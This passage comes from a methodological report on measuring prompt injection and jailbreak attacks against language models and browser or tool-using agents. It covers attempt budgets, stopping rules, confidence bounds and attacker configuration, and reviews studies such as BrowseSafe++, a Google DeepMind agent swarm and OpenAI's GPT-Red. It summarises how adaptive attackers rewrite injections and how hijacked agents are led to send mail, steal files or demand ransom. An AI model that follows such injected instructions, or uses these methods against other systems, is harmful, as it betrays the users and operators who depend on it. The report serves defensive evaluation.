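A report therefore needs a curve of the share of goals reached after 1, 2, 5, 10 and more attempts, along with the result for each goal. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports such a curve for four models, with budgets from 10 to 100 attempts. Most successes came early, but the stronger models took many more attempts to break. A limit on attempts would thus protect the stronger models considerably and the weaker ones hardly at all, which a single success rate at 100 attempts would not have shown.

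### Forecasts from small budgets

Large searches are expensive, so researchers have looked for a rule that predicts their results from smaller ones. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), by Hughes and colleagues, studied an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request. It found that S(N), the success rate with N attempts per goal, roughly followed −log S(N) = a·N⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants fitted to each case. Plotting −log S(N) against N on logarithmic axes gives a straight line, which a tester can extend to larger budgets. The alterations that worked had no clear relation to the content of the request, so it was reasonable to treat attempts as random draws.

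Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a similar rule from the differences between goals. They assume that the success probabilities of the goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of goals still unreached then falls roughly in proportion to N⁻ᵅ. If a tester has measured the success rate at n attempts, the forecast for a larger number N is

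S(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − S(n)) × (n/N)ᵅ.

For example, suppose an attacker reaches 60% of goals within 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84% if α = 0.4, but if α = 0.1, meaning that many goals have a chance of success close to zero, it is 68%. The tester needs the results for each goal to estimate α.

Feng and colleagues predicted success rates at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. On GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration did worse than the ADV-LLM attack with one attempt per goal, but better by 15 attempts.

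*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) later applied a version of this method to a different attack, with less favourable results. The fitted model failed to match even the measured success rate it was supposed to start from, so the study draws no conclusion beyond 100 attempts, although its curves were still rising there. This failure doesn't refute the original method, because the study had changed the model to allow for unreachable goals and fitted it with a different technique. It does show that a forecast needs checking against the data before anyone relies on it.

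*Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested budgets of around 10,000 attempts on 400 requests and found no fixed power law. It also explains why some curves seem to switch to exponential decay at large budgets. Any test uses a finite list of goals, so once most have been reached, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest few. If one goal remains, with success probability p, the expected share of unreached goals is multiplied by (1 − p) with each attempt, which is exponential decay. A different list of goals could therefore produce a different curve at large budgets.

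A curve of attack success against search budget is a measurement only within the tested range. Extending it to larger budgets requires assumptions about the goals the attacker hasn't yet reached, which are the ones the tester knows least about.

Repeating an attack can raise its success rate against agents as well as chatbots. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests of agent hijacking, its term for prompt injection that makes an agent carry out an attacker's task. The tests used an agent built on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average attack success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. CAISI concludes that testing with several attempts may give a more realistic estimate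 of the risk where attackers can repeat an attack.

The 80% is lower than a simple calculation would suggest. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of 25 independent attempts would almost always succeed. So the chances must have varied widely between attacks, with some close to zero. CAISI also published the rate for each task, and notes that the tasks differ in harm as well as difficulty. The average could fall because an agent stopped sending harmless emails, even if it still ran malicious scripts.

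### BrowseSafe++: up to 64 attempts

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the larger recent tests of an adaptive attacker with a stated cap. It tested seven browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user, against prompt injections that had mostly appeared on real websites. Each agent faced the same 1,024 tasks.

For each task, the attacker began with the original injection. If it failed, one language model analysed the failure and another rewrote the injection. The program then reset the test environment and ran the agent again. A verifier with criteria fixed in advance checked the agent's answer and any changes it had made. The search ended at the first success or after 64 attempts.

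The table gives the published rates. The third column is a limit calculated from the second column as 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, the highest rate that could be expected from 64 independent repeats of the unchanged injection.

| Target | Original injection, one attempt | Limit for 64 repeats | Adapted, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
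| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

The rise from 0.49–4.00% to 30.66–95.41% combines the effects of rewriting the injections and making more attempts. For GPT-5.5, Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, repetition alone can't account for the rise. Even if the true success rate of the original injections on GPT-5.5 were twice the measured rate, 64 repeats would succeed on at most 47% of tasks. That limit is probably far too high, because the original injections may have had no chance of working on most tasks. For Sonnet 5, the published rates don't show how much the rewriting contributed. Measuring the effect of repetition would require running the unchanged injections 64 times.

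Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with a detector that screens each page for injections. After 8 attempts, the attacker had succeeded on 78.91% of tasks without the detector and 60.35% with it, a difference of almost 19 points. After 64 attempts, the rates were 93.55% and 84.18%, a difference of about 9 points. Someone selling the detector would prefer to report the results at 8 attempts because they show a larger benefit, but those results are also more relevant to a service that can identify and block an attacker after a few tries.

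The figures at 8 attempts also show the effect of adaptation. A constant 4% chance of success per attempt would give at most 28% after 8 attempts, far below the 78.91% that the attacker achieved without the detector. The same chance would give 93% after 64 attempts, almost exactly the observed rate. The rate at 8 attempts therefore rules out independent attempts with equal chances of success, although the rates at 1 and 64 attempts alone would be consistent with them.

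### When a search stops

Most automated searches stop at the first success or at a cap, whichever comes first. This saves money and is enough to show which goals the attacker can reach. But it makes the success rate per attempt misleading, because hard goals get more attempts than easy ones.

Suppose 50 goals have a 50% chance of success per attempt and 50 have no chance, with a cap of 20 attempts per goal. The easy goals take about two attempts each and the impossible ones take all 20, so the log contains 50 successes in about 1,100 attempts, or 4.5%. The average chance of success on a first attempt is 25%. The 1.8% in the running example has the same defect, since 1,400 of the 1,640 attempts went to goals the attacker never achieved.

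A tester can instead make all 20 attempts at every goal, even after one succeeds. The log then shows how often attempts at each goal fail, and the success rate per attempt is a fair average. This works well for an attacker that repeats the same request. An adaptive attacker that continues after a success will probably send close copies of the input that worked, so its later successes reveal little about how hard the goal was to reach.

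When the cap on attempts is low, their order also affects the result. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* compared two orders for the same library of 30 attacks on GPT-5.2. Trying the attacks with the best past record first succeeded on 36% of requests at the first attempt and on 77% within five. When a language model chose the order to suit each request, the rates were 39% and 79%. Against a defence that tries to reconstruct the user's real intention, the language model's order improved the first-attempt rate by 19 points but the five-attempt rate by only 5. If the attacker had tried all 30 attacks on each request, the order would have affected the number of attempts needed for a success but hardly the share of requests on which the attacker succeeded.

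An automated search often stops when the judge labels a response a success, so a false positive can end the search before a real success. Nguyen and colleagues note that this stopping rule can change which responses the target generates. A better judge can later correct the verdict on the stored response, but it can't recover the attempts the attacker would have made next.

Human red-teamers usually stop when they think they have done enough, which makes their success rates hard to interpret even if their reasons are good. In the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded when the model was undefended, and 43.7% succeeded when it used a defence called Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text from untrusted text. Participants put different amounts of effort into different scenarios, and they had a reason to continue after a success because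 the competition paid for the shortest successful input. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that the defence made the model weaker. A tester who stops by judgement should at least record the time spent, the number of attempts and the reason for stopping.

### Unfinished searches

If a search reaches its cap of 20 attempts without success, the tester knows only that a success would have taken more than 20. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a survival study ends while some patients are still alive.

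Leaving out searches that fail within the query budget makes a target look easier to break than it is. Nasr and colleagues report the median number of queries that their automated search needed, but count only the cases in which it succeeded within 800 queries. For GPT-5 Mini with the Spotlighting defence, that median is 73.5, but the search succeeded in only 47% of cases, so the median over all cases is above 800. Adding Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, to the undefended model lowered the success rate from 75% to 69%. It also lowered the median from 58 queries to 38, which on its own would suggest that the defence helped the attacker.

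Another method is to count each failure as if it had succeeded at the cap. Chen and colleagues do this for the detector in BrowseSafe++, with a cap of 64, and report that the mean number of attempts rose from 9.73 without the detector to 16.98 with it. Their figures imply that successful searches took about 6 attempts on average without the detector and 8 with it, so most of the increase comes from the additional failures, each counted as 64 attempts. A cap of 128 would have made both means higher, even if no more attacks had succeeded. A mean calculated this way is a lower bound on the true mean, and two such means are comparable only if they use the same cap.

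A cap on attempts can change results substantially because the number of attempts needed often varies widely. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) describes an attacker that eventually reached every goal on all 40 models tested. The median was below 10 rounds on 31 of the models, but the hardest goal took from 6 to 926 rounds, depending on the model. A small cap would have left results for the typical goal unchanged but made some models look safe against the hardest ones.

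The success curve avoids these problems up to the cap. If goals had different caps, perhaps because money ran out, the tester can still estimate the curve with survival analysis. Suppose an attacker reaches 20 of 100 goals within 10 attempts. The tester then drops 40 of the remaining 80 at random and continues with the other 40, and the attacker reaches 10 of those by attempt 20. Dividing the 30 successes by 100 goals gives 30%, but this counts the dropped goals as unreached after 20 attempts, when they were only tried 10 times. A better estimate multiplies the 80% of goals unreached after 10 attempts by the 75% of continued goals still unreached after 20, which gives 60% unreached and 40% reached. This estimate is valid only if the dropped goals were no harder than the ones that stayed. If the tester dropped the goals that looked hopeless, 40% is too high.

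### Stopping or reporting when the result pleases

A researcher who wants a high success rate can extend the searches that have failed. Suppose a new attack and an old one both have a 5% chance of success on each attempt at every goal, independent of other attempts. After 20 attempts per goal, each attack should achieve about 64% of the goals. If the researcher then gives only the new attack another 20 attempts at each remaining goal, its expected success rate rises to about 87%, and it appears much better than the old one.

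A developer who wants a clean result can run several searches and publish only one that found nothing. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, a search of 20 attempts at one goal finds nothing 36% of the time. A developer who runs three such searches has a 74% chance of getting at least one clean result.

Choosing the best of several complete runs has a similar effect. If an attack reaches 30% of 50 goals on average, and the outcomes vary independently from run to run, the best of five runs will show about 37% or 38%.

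A transcript of a failure proves that the failure is possible, regardless of how the search was budgeted or stopped. For rates and null results, however, the tester should fix the search cap and the stopping rule before the search begins, report every run, and explain any change. If a tester extends a search because an idea looks promising, the report can give the result at the planned cap as well as the final one.

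### What a null result bounds

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts at a goal and all fail. If the attempts are independent and each has a success probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 20 failures, the exact limit is 13.9%. This is weak reassurance, since a true success rate of 5% per attempt is well within the limit and would give an attacker a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

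*Depth, Not Breadth* gives an upper limit of 3.6% on the success rate for conditions in which its attack never succeeded. This matches zero successes in 100 trials with a two-sided interval, rather than the one-sided limit above. The usual bootstrap, which resamples the data, would have given an interval from 0 to 0 because there were no successes to resample.

Combining failures from several goals can greatly understate the attacker's chance of success. In the running example, the attacker made 1,400 failed attempts on 70 goals, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/1,400, or about 0.2% per attempt. But the tester selected those goals because the attacker had failed on them. Suppose instead that each of 100 goals had a 5% chance of success per attempt. After 20 attempts on each, the attacker would have failed on about 36 goals by chance alone, for a total of 720 failed attempts.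 Applying the rule of three to those failures would give an upper bound of about 0.4%, although the true chance is 5%.

The rule of three also fails when attempts depend on each other. For example, an attacker might settle on one approach at the start of each run, with an even chance of choosing one that never works or one that succeeds on 10% of attempts. Its average success rate is then 5% per attempt. If attempts were independent at that rate, 100 in a row would fail in only 0.6% of runs. Here that happens in about half of runs, and the rule then gives an upper limit of 3%. The limit is therefore too low in about half of runs, although the method is meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

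The remedy is to count independent runs instead of attempts. If ten fresh runs of 100 attempts all fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance that another such run succeeds is about 26%. With a single failed run, the limit is 95%, which is too high to be informative. Nasr and colleagues found high variance between runs of their automated search and expected several restarts to improve it considerably. Most of their searches levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, but a single run that has stopped improving may be stuck.

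Even a well-calculated limit applies only to the attacker that made the attempts. Nasr and colleagues could compare people with the program on 29 scenarios. The program succeeded on about 20 of them (69%), but for every scenario, at least one participant succeeded.

### Generous budgets or equal budgets

Researchers disagree about how large a budget should be. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks ample resources. They used automated search, attackers trained by trial and error, and people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each of the twelve defences, they chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, and most of the success rates were above 90%. They wanted to find out whether a defence works at all, and explicitly did not study how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it within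 24 hours.

They also warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they followed each defence's original test procedure, so the benchmarks, goals and attacks differ. A defence with a 71% attack success rate is therefore not necessarily stronger than one with 96%, although both can be broken.

Researchers who want to rank attacks or defences argue for equal budgets. Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna depended on their budgets. In the original test, an attack that rewrites requests succeeded on 64% of goals with up to 25 responses, and an attack based on fictional scenarios succeeded on 32% with one response. When both were allowed five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the fictional one rose to 66%. This does not prove that the fictional attack is better, because the new limit also cut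 the rewriting attack from five separate starting points to one, and that attack still used additional calls to the model.

Very large budgets may also stop distinguishing between targets, which is another reason not to rely on them alone. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to an old model, Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, their strictest automated judge found no successes. With 100 responses per request, it found at least one success on half of the requests, and one author's informal check put the share at 42%. If repeating unaltered requests works this often, an unlimited budget may break nearly every model, and the useful result will be how large a budget it took to break each one.

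But an equal budget can be too small to be informative. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own defence and several rivals with the same six adaptive attacks, which is a suitable design for a ranking. They used only 40 cases for each target model, against 420 for fixed attacks, because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive. With 40 cases, each one changes the measured rate by 2.5 percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% has a 95% interval from roughly 35% to 65%. The test can distinguish a defence that fails on half the cases from one that fails on a few, but not two with similar failure rates.

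The two approaches suit different decisions. A developer deciding whether to trust a defence with valuable data needs to know whether a determined attacker can break it, and so should want the largest budget available. A buyer choosing between two defences needs to know which one holds out longer against the same effort. A success curve that continues to a large cap can help both, provided the attacker puts the same effort into each defence. Equal numbers of attempts don't guarantee this, because an attack designed to beat one defence may be poorly suited to the other. For a fair ranking, the tester has to give the attacker equal time to study and adapt to each defence before the counted attempts begin.

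## The attacker's model, training and starting material

Two attackers with the same budget can differ greatly in strength. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) reports a test of four attackers, each given 150 queries per scenario against Gemini 4 Argon. The model resisted three of them in all 100 scenarios, but the fourth succeeded in 13. A robustness figure therefore describes how one target performed against one attacker. A reader told only that a model resisted 100% of attacks can't tell whether the model was strong or the attacker was weak.

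### What identifies an attacker

The name of the attacking program is seldom enough. For an automated attacker, a report should state:

- the model that writes the attacks, its version, and its reasoning setting (how much it may think before it answers);
- what the attacker can see of the target, which may be only success or failure, or may include full responses, written reasoning and a defence's internal scores;
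- any training as an attacker, and the targets and tasks it practised on;
- the examples and instructions it starts with;
- any memory it carries from one goal to the next.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) gives most of these details for an attacker that rewrites deceptive pop-ups on web pages. The attacker runs on Qwen3-VL-8B and starts from a default page. It has access to a written description of each defence and to the defence's feedback, but not to its weights. It may test up to 10 versions of a page, and it carries nothing over to the next page or defence. Its average success rates of about 92% are against target agents that run on the same model.

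Testers can also change the attacker between targets by accident. In *ACEA* (2026), a contest between attacking and defending systems, the attacker was in a different state for one of the four targets than for the other three. Differences between that target's results and the others' may therefore come from the attacker as well as the target. The study's main comparison is sound because the attacker was in the same state for both targets compared.

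### Google DeepMind's agent swarm

The Google DeepMind study tests prompt injection against tool-using agents. In each of the 100 scenarios, a user gives the target agent a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker may insert text into the result of the last tool call. A fixed scoring rule, not a judge model, counts the attack as successful if the target's next step is a specific unrelated tool call, such as logging a health reading, with almost exactly the right details. Kurakin and colleagues mostly chose goals that do no direct harm, to measure whether the target follows stray instructions rather than whether it recognises danger.

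The attacker consists of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team receives a strategy from a store of approaches that worked before. The agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. Each agent may query the target up to 20 times, so a search uses at most 320 queries. The search ends at the first success. The resistance rate is the share of scenarios in which no attempt succeeded. The Gemini targets ran without safety classifiers or external injection defences, so the rates describe the models alone.

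The table shows the percentage of scenarios that each Gemini target resisted for 150 queries, with the target's reasoning hidden from the attacker.

| Target | 3.6 Flash attacks | 3.7 Flash attacks | 3.8 Flash attacks | 4 Argon attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

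When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker and used the full 320 queries, its own resistance was 66% and Gemini 3.8 Flash's was 10%. By the rule of three, each score of 100% is compatible with the attacker used in that test succeeding in up to about 3% of similar scenarios. The stronger attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios, and in 34% with more queries.

The choice of attacker matters most for targets of moderate strength. When Gemini 4 Argon replaced Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance as a target fell from 73% to 34%. The resistance of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model, fell only from 3% to 1%, because the weaker attacker had already succeeded almost every time.

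The result also depends on what the attacker can see. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the attacker, showing it the target's reasoning lowered resistance from 100% to 92% for Gemini 4 Argon and from 73% to 61% for Gemini 3.8 Flash itself.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that a model's strength as an attacker is related to its skill in other areas of computer security. Gemini 4 Argon did far better than the other attackers on ExploitBench, which tests finding and exploiting software flaws. But GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were about equally successful at injection, even though they scored 54% and 32% on that test. With only five attackers compared, a score from another test is at best a rough guide. The researchers also observed that Gemini 4 Argon's agents consulted the shared rankings more often and converged on promising strategies sooner. Part of its advantage may therefore depend on working in a group,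 and it might lead by less as a single agent.

Small differences in these results deserve little weight. The study reports a resistance of 11% in one table and 17% in another for Gemini 3.8 Flash attacking Gemini 3.6 Flash, although it describes the conditions in the same way.

### Memory carried between scenarios

The strategy store is a form of memory in which each entry describes an approach and lists examples that worked. For the main tests, Kurakin and colleagues filled the store by repeatedly running the evaluation against an older Gemini model, and then froze the store. They also tried a store that stayed empty, and one that began empty and gained an entry whenever the attacker succeeded in a new way. The next table shows the percentage of scenarios that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted for 150 queries.

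| Attacker | Empty and frozen | Prepared and frozen | Empty at first, then updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 91 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 35 | 34 | 5 |

The same target, with the same query limit, resisted from 5% to 91% of scenarios. The prepared store helped the weaker attacker by 18 percentage points and the stronger one by 1 point. Updating an empty store during the test helped both by 30 points. If Kurakin and colleagues had named only the strongest attacker's model and the query limit, readers could not have known whether to expect the target to resist 34% of scenarios or 5%.

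Updating the strategy store during a test can also make the result depend on the order of the scenarios. Suppose a test has three scenarios, A, B and C. The attacker can break A unaided, and the strategy that works on A also breaks B and C, which the attacker can't break otherwise. If A comes first, the attacker breaks all three and the target's resistance is 0%. If A comes last, the attacker breaks only A, and the resistance is 67%. With a frozen empty store, the resistance is 67% in any order.

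The number of scenarios also matters because a longer test gives the attacker more chances to learn. If the tester runs several scenarios at once, the result may depend on which search finishes first. The usual confidence interval for 100 scenarios doesn't account for these effects because it treats the scenarios as independent. Kurakin and colleagues publish one figure for each condition, so the size of the order effect in their test is unknown.

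Learning during a test is realistic, because an attacker who has hijacked one customer's agent will probably try the same approach on the next. So 5% may be a better guide than 34% to how Gemini 3.8 Flash would fare in a sustained campaign. To make such a figure reproducible, the tester can repeat the whole test in several random orders, with an empty store each time, and publish the spread. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did something similar at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*. Their attacker carried lessons between ten data-theft tasks and chose which to try next. They ran it three times from a fresh start and plotted the average and the range.

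### Starting examples

An attacker's starting examples can work better than anything it writes itself. *AutoDojo*, a benchmark by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to rewrite injections for a particular agent and defence. It starts with injections from existing attacks, tests a new version in each of six rounds, and returns the best new version. Against GPT-4o-mini without a defence, the fixed injection among the starting examples succeeded in 58.6% of cases and the rewritten injections in 52.4%. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 50.4% and 34.7%.

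A rule forbids the program to return a starting example unchanged, so it has to rewrite the injections. The rewritten injections are subtler, which helps against a filter but makes them less effective as plain commands when there is no filter. With the PIGuard filter, the fixed injection never succeeded against GPT-4o-mini, while the rewritten ones succeeded in 28.0% of cases.

Ma and colleagues chose the rule to isolate what adaptation adds. They acknowledge that a real attacker would use whichever injection worked better, so the undefended GPT-4o-mini is vulnerable on at least 58.6% of these cases. The 52.4% figure fairly measures the rewriting procedure but underestimates the risk.

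They also varied the attacker while keeping GPT-4o-mini and PIGuard as the target. Three different rewriting models had success rates of 28.0%, 26.2% and 24.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences may be due to chance. This result doesn't contradict the much larger effect that Google DeepMind found with newer targets, longer searches and a wider range of attackers. Telling the rewriting model why each injection had failed, and giving it the filter's scores, lowered the success rate from 28.0% to 23.4%. The model concentrated on getting past the filter and weakened its instructions to the agent. Extra access therefore doesn't always make an attacker stronger, although it did in the Google DeepMind study.

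### Training against particular targets

Some attackers are trained before the test begins. Ma and colleagues compared their program with two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. At first they limited the training to the number of queries their own program used. When they allowed the full training described in the original publications, both attackers improved against nearly every defence. Identifying a trained attacker therefore requires stating how much training it received as well as its name.

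The models an attacker trains against can affect its results in ways that favour one tested model over another. Reflection, an AI developer, commissioned the security company Gray Swan to test its open-weight model Beam with an automated attacker called Shade. Shade's models learned from a wide range of strategies, including real attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, and make as many as 200 attempts per scenario. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the prompt injection attacker trained against Anthropic's Claude models, and that readers should be wary of using its results to compare models.

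If Shade learned to exploit habits peculiar to Claude, the comparison will understate Claude's robustness relative to Beam's. But practice against a resistant target might also produce a better attacker in general, so the comparison can't be corrected by assuming the direction of the bias. Training a second attacker against Beam in the same way and running both attackers on both models would test for the bias directly. Regardless of the bias, Shade found a successful attack on Beam in most of the injection scenarios.

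Reflection's own injection tests used one fixed message, which succeeded less often than the attacks in Gray Swan's tests, in 3.1% of cases on one set of tasks and 3.6% on another. The attacker's skill explains only part of the difference, because Gray Swan used different tasks and software, and Shade had many attempts at each scenario.

### What OpenAI discloses about GPT-Red

GPT-Red is an internal OpenAI attacker that outsiders can't run, but Wallace and colleagues describe it in some detail. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a varied group of models, up to and including GPT-5.5. This training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's recent commercial models. On the harder of the ten data-theft tasks, GPT-Red continued to make progress where an ordinary GPT-5.5 with the same tools stalled. Listing the attacker only as "GPT-5.5" would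 therefore not be enough to identify it.

During training, GPT-Red is allowed to change a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. It usually receives the user's latest message and the content it will alter, and it can query the target a limited number of times. After a query, it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did, and often the probabilities the target assigned to its own words. An outsider attacking a finished product would often lack this information, so GPT-Red's success rate may be higher than an equally skilled outsider's.

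OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and used GPT-Red to test it. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attack arrives in the user's own message. The rate is calculated per attempt, not per goal. It is good evidence that the training worked against GPT-Red, but a differently trained attacker might do better.

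Wallace and colleagues partly address this by keeping some material out of training, including the strongest half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and all agentic coding tasks. On these harder tests of indirect injection, GPT-5.6's resistance was between 50% and 89%. But many of the attacks still came from GPT-Red, so the tests show more about unfamiliar tasks than about unfamiliar attackers.

The same question applies to older models. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI used attacks from precursors of GPT-Red in training from GPT-5.2 onwards, but OpenAI says GPT-5.3 was the first model trained this way. Anyone who tests GPT-5.2 with GPT-Red needs to know which is right, because training on those attacks would give GPT-5.2 an advantage.

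### Human attackers

A report on human red-teaming also needs to state how many people took part, what experience they had, how they were paid and what they could see. The *Beam Model Technical Report* mentions 1,000 hours of red-teaming with the company Handshake and 500 with Mercor. Those 1,500 hours could mean 15 people working 100 hours each or 500 people working three hours each. A few people with plenty of time can study one target closely, while a large group will probably try a wider range of ideas.

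Pay affects which attacks people look for. An hourly wage gives testers little reason to prefer a hard goal to an easy one, whereas a prize for the first success on each goal encourages them to spread out across goals. Access also matters, so researchers should report whether human testers could read the target's reasoning, which helped Google DeepMind's automated attackers, and whether they learned the verdict after every attempt.

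OpenAI's comparison of GPT-Red with people shows why these details are necessary. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios from a public injection competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people on these scenarios when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query the target and revise. Much of the gap between GPT-Red and people may therefore come from the opportunity to search rather than from GPT-Red's special training. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

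People also remember what they learned from earlier goals, and a tester can't erase that memory. Someone who breaks the third scenario will try the same idea on the fourth. Giving each participant the scenarios in a different random order keeps the same scenarios from always coming late and looking easier. It doesn't help with comparisons over time, because the same people will have another year's experience if they return a year later.

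### Frozen or current attackers

To track progress from one model to the next, a tester can freeze the attacker by keeping its model, instructions, starting material and settings unchanged. Any difference in results between two targets then comes from the targets or from chance. Unlike a fixed list of attack texts, a frozen attacker still adapts within each search.

A frozen attacker becomes less effective as the models it attacks improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash, used as the attacker, never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so testing Argon's successor with it could not reveal any further improvement. Kurakin and colleagues met the same problem with Prompt Siren, the only openly available adaptive attacker that they could reproduce. It succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences. Their own attacker, here running on GLM-5.3 with 25 queries,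 succeeded in 6, but there were too few successes to establish which attacker is better.

Developers can also train their systems against a known attacker. In the pop-up study, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their own default attack pages, and the success rate of those pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups with one type of agent and 77% with the other, so it had probably learned to distrust pop-ups in general. Ma and colleagues would respond to such a detector by rerunning their search, which can adapt to the new defence.

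Using the strongest attacker available at each release gives a better measure of present risk, but the results are not directly comparable across releases. If Google had tested each new Gemini model only with that same model as attacker, resistance would have been 17%, 82%, 73% and 87%, according to the Google DeepMind table. The fall from 82% to 73% would look like a setback and the rise to 87% like a modest recovery.

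A tester can resolve this by running the old and new attackers side by side on the old and new targets. The four pairings for the last step are already in the table:

| Target | Old attacker (3.8 Flash) | New attacker (4 Argon) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |

The simple series rises 14 points, from 73% to 87%. With the new attacker on both targets, the improvement is 53 points, from 34% to 87%. With the old attacker on both, it is 27 points, from 73% to 100%, which is the largest improvement that could be measured with that attacker because 100% is the limit. The simple series greatly understates the target's improvement because the attacker improved at the same time.

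The change from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash is less clear. Resistance fell from 82% to 77% with the older attacker but rose from 70% to 73% with the newer one. With 100 scenarios, both changes could be due to chance, so the drop is not evidence that 3.8 Flash was easier to attack.

Side-by-side testing works best when the stronger attacker does better against every target. Wallace and colleagues found nearly this pattern when they tested successive versions of an attacker against successive versions of the defender it trained with. But attackers trained without a defender that improved alongside them became specialized and did worse against models they had not trained against. If the old or new attacker is specialized in this way, the two may produce different rankings of the targets, and the tester should publish both rankings instead of averaging them.

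The method requires two extra runs at each release, one with the old attacker on the new target and one with the new attacker on the old target. It also requires access to both old models. A company can keep its own models, but an outside tester who attacks with a commercial model may lose access when the provider withdraws it. An open-weight attacker avoids that risk if the tester also saves its instructions, software and strategy store. It need not be the strongest attacker, because it is used to make successive tests comparable, but it must succeed often enough for the tester to detect a change in the target.

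## Random variation when a finding is run again

A tester can reuse the same attacker, target settings and budget and still get a different result, partly by chance. Until the tester measures how much results vary by chance, they can infer little about a new model version or defence from a change in results. The usual first step is to fix the "seed", but red-teamers use this word for several different things.

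### What "seed" means

"Seed" can mean three things, so readers can't tell from "we fixed the seed" alone what was fixed. A random seed is a number that starts the pseudorandom generator a program uses to make random choices, and the same number gives the same sequence of choices. A seed example is a starting input for a search, such as the existing injections that Ma and colleagues gave their rewriting program. A seed instruction is a description that an auditing tool uses to build a test scenario.

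Two runs of Petri, an open-source auditing tool that began at Anthropic, can produce quite different conversations from the same seed instruction because an auditor model improvises from it. The auditor reads the short seed, invents a user, writes a system prompt and talks with the target for up to 30 turns by default, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes. A judge model then scores the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the target sees only what the auditor has prepared, never the seed.

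Petri comes with more than 170 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, so "all default seeds" means a different test in different versions. The documentation asks researchers to cite two publications about the tool, but it doesn't ask them to cite the seeds. To repeat an audit, a reader needs the full text of the seeds, the version of Petri, the auditor and judge models, and the turn limit.

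In Bloom, a related tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour, the seed is a configuration file. It describes the behaviour, names the models that run the test, and may include example transcripts. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) ask users to always cite this file with their results. The same request appears in the documentation for Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current implementation. Conversations still vary between runs with the same file, because a model writes new scenarios each time and adapts to the target's replies. For single-turn tests, users can force Bloom to send identical prompts.

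### Why temperature zero is not enough

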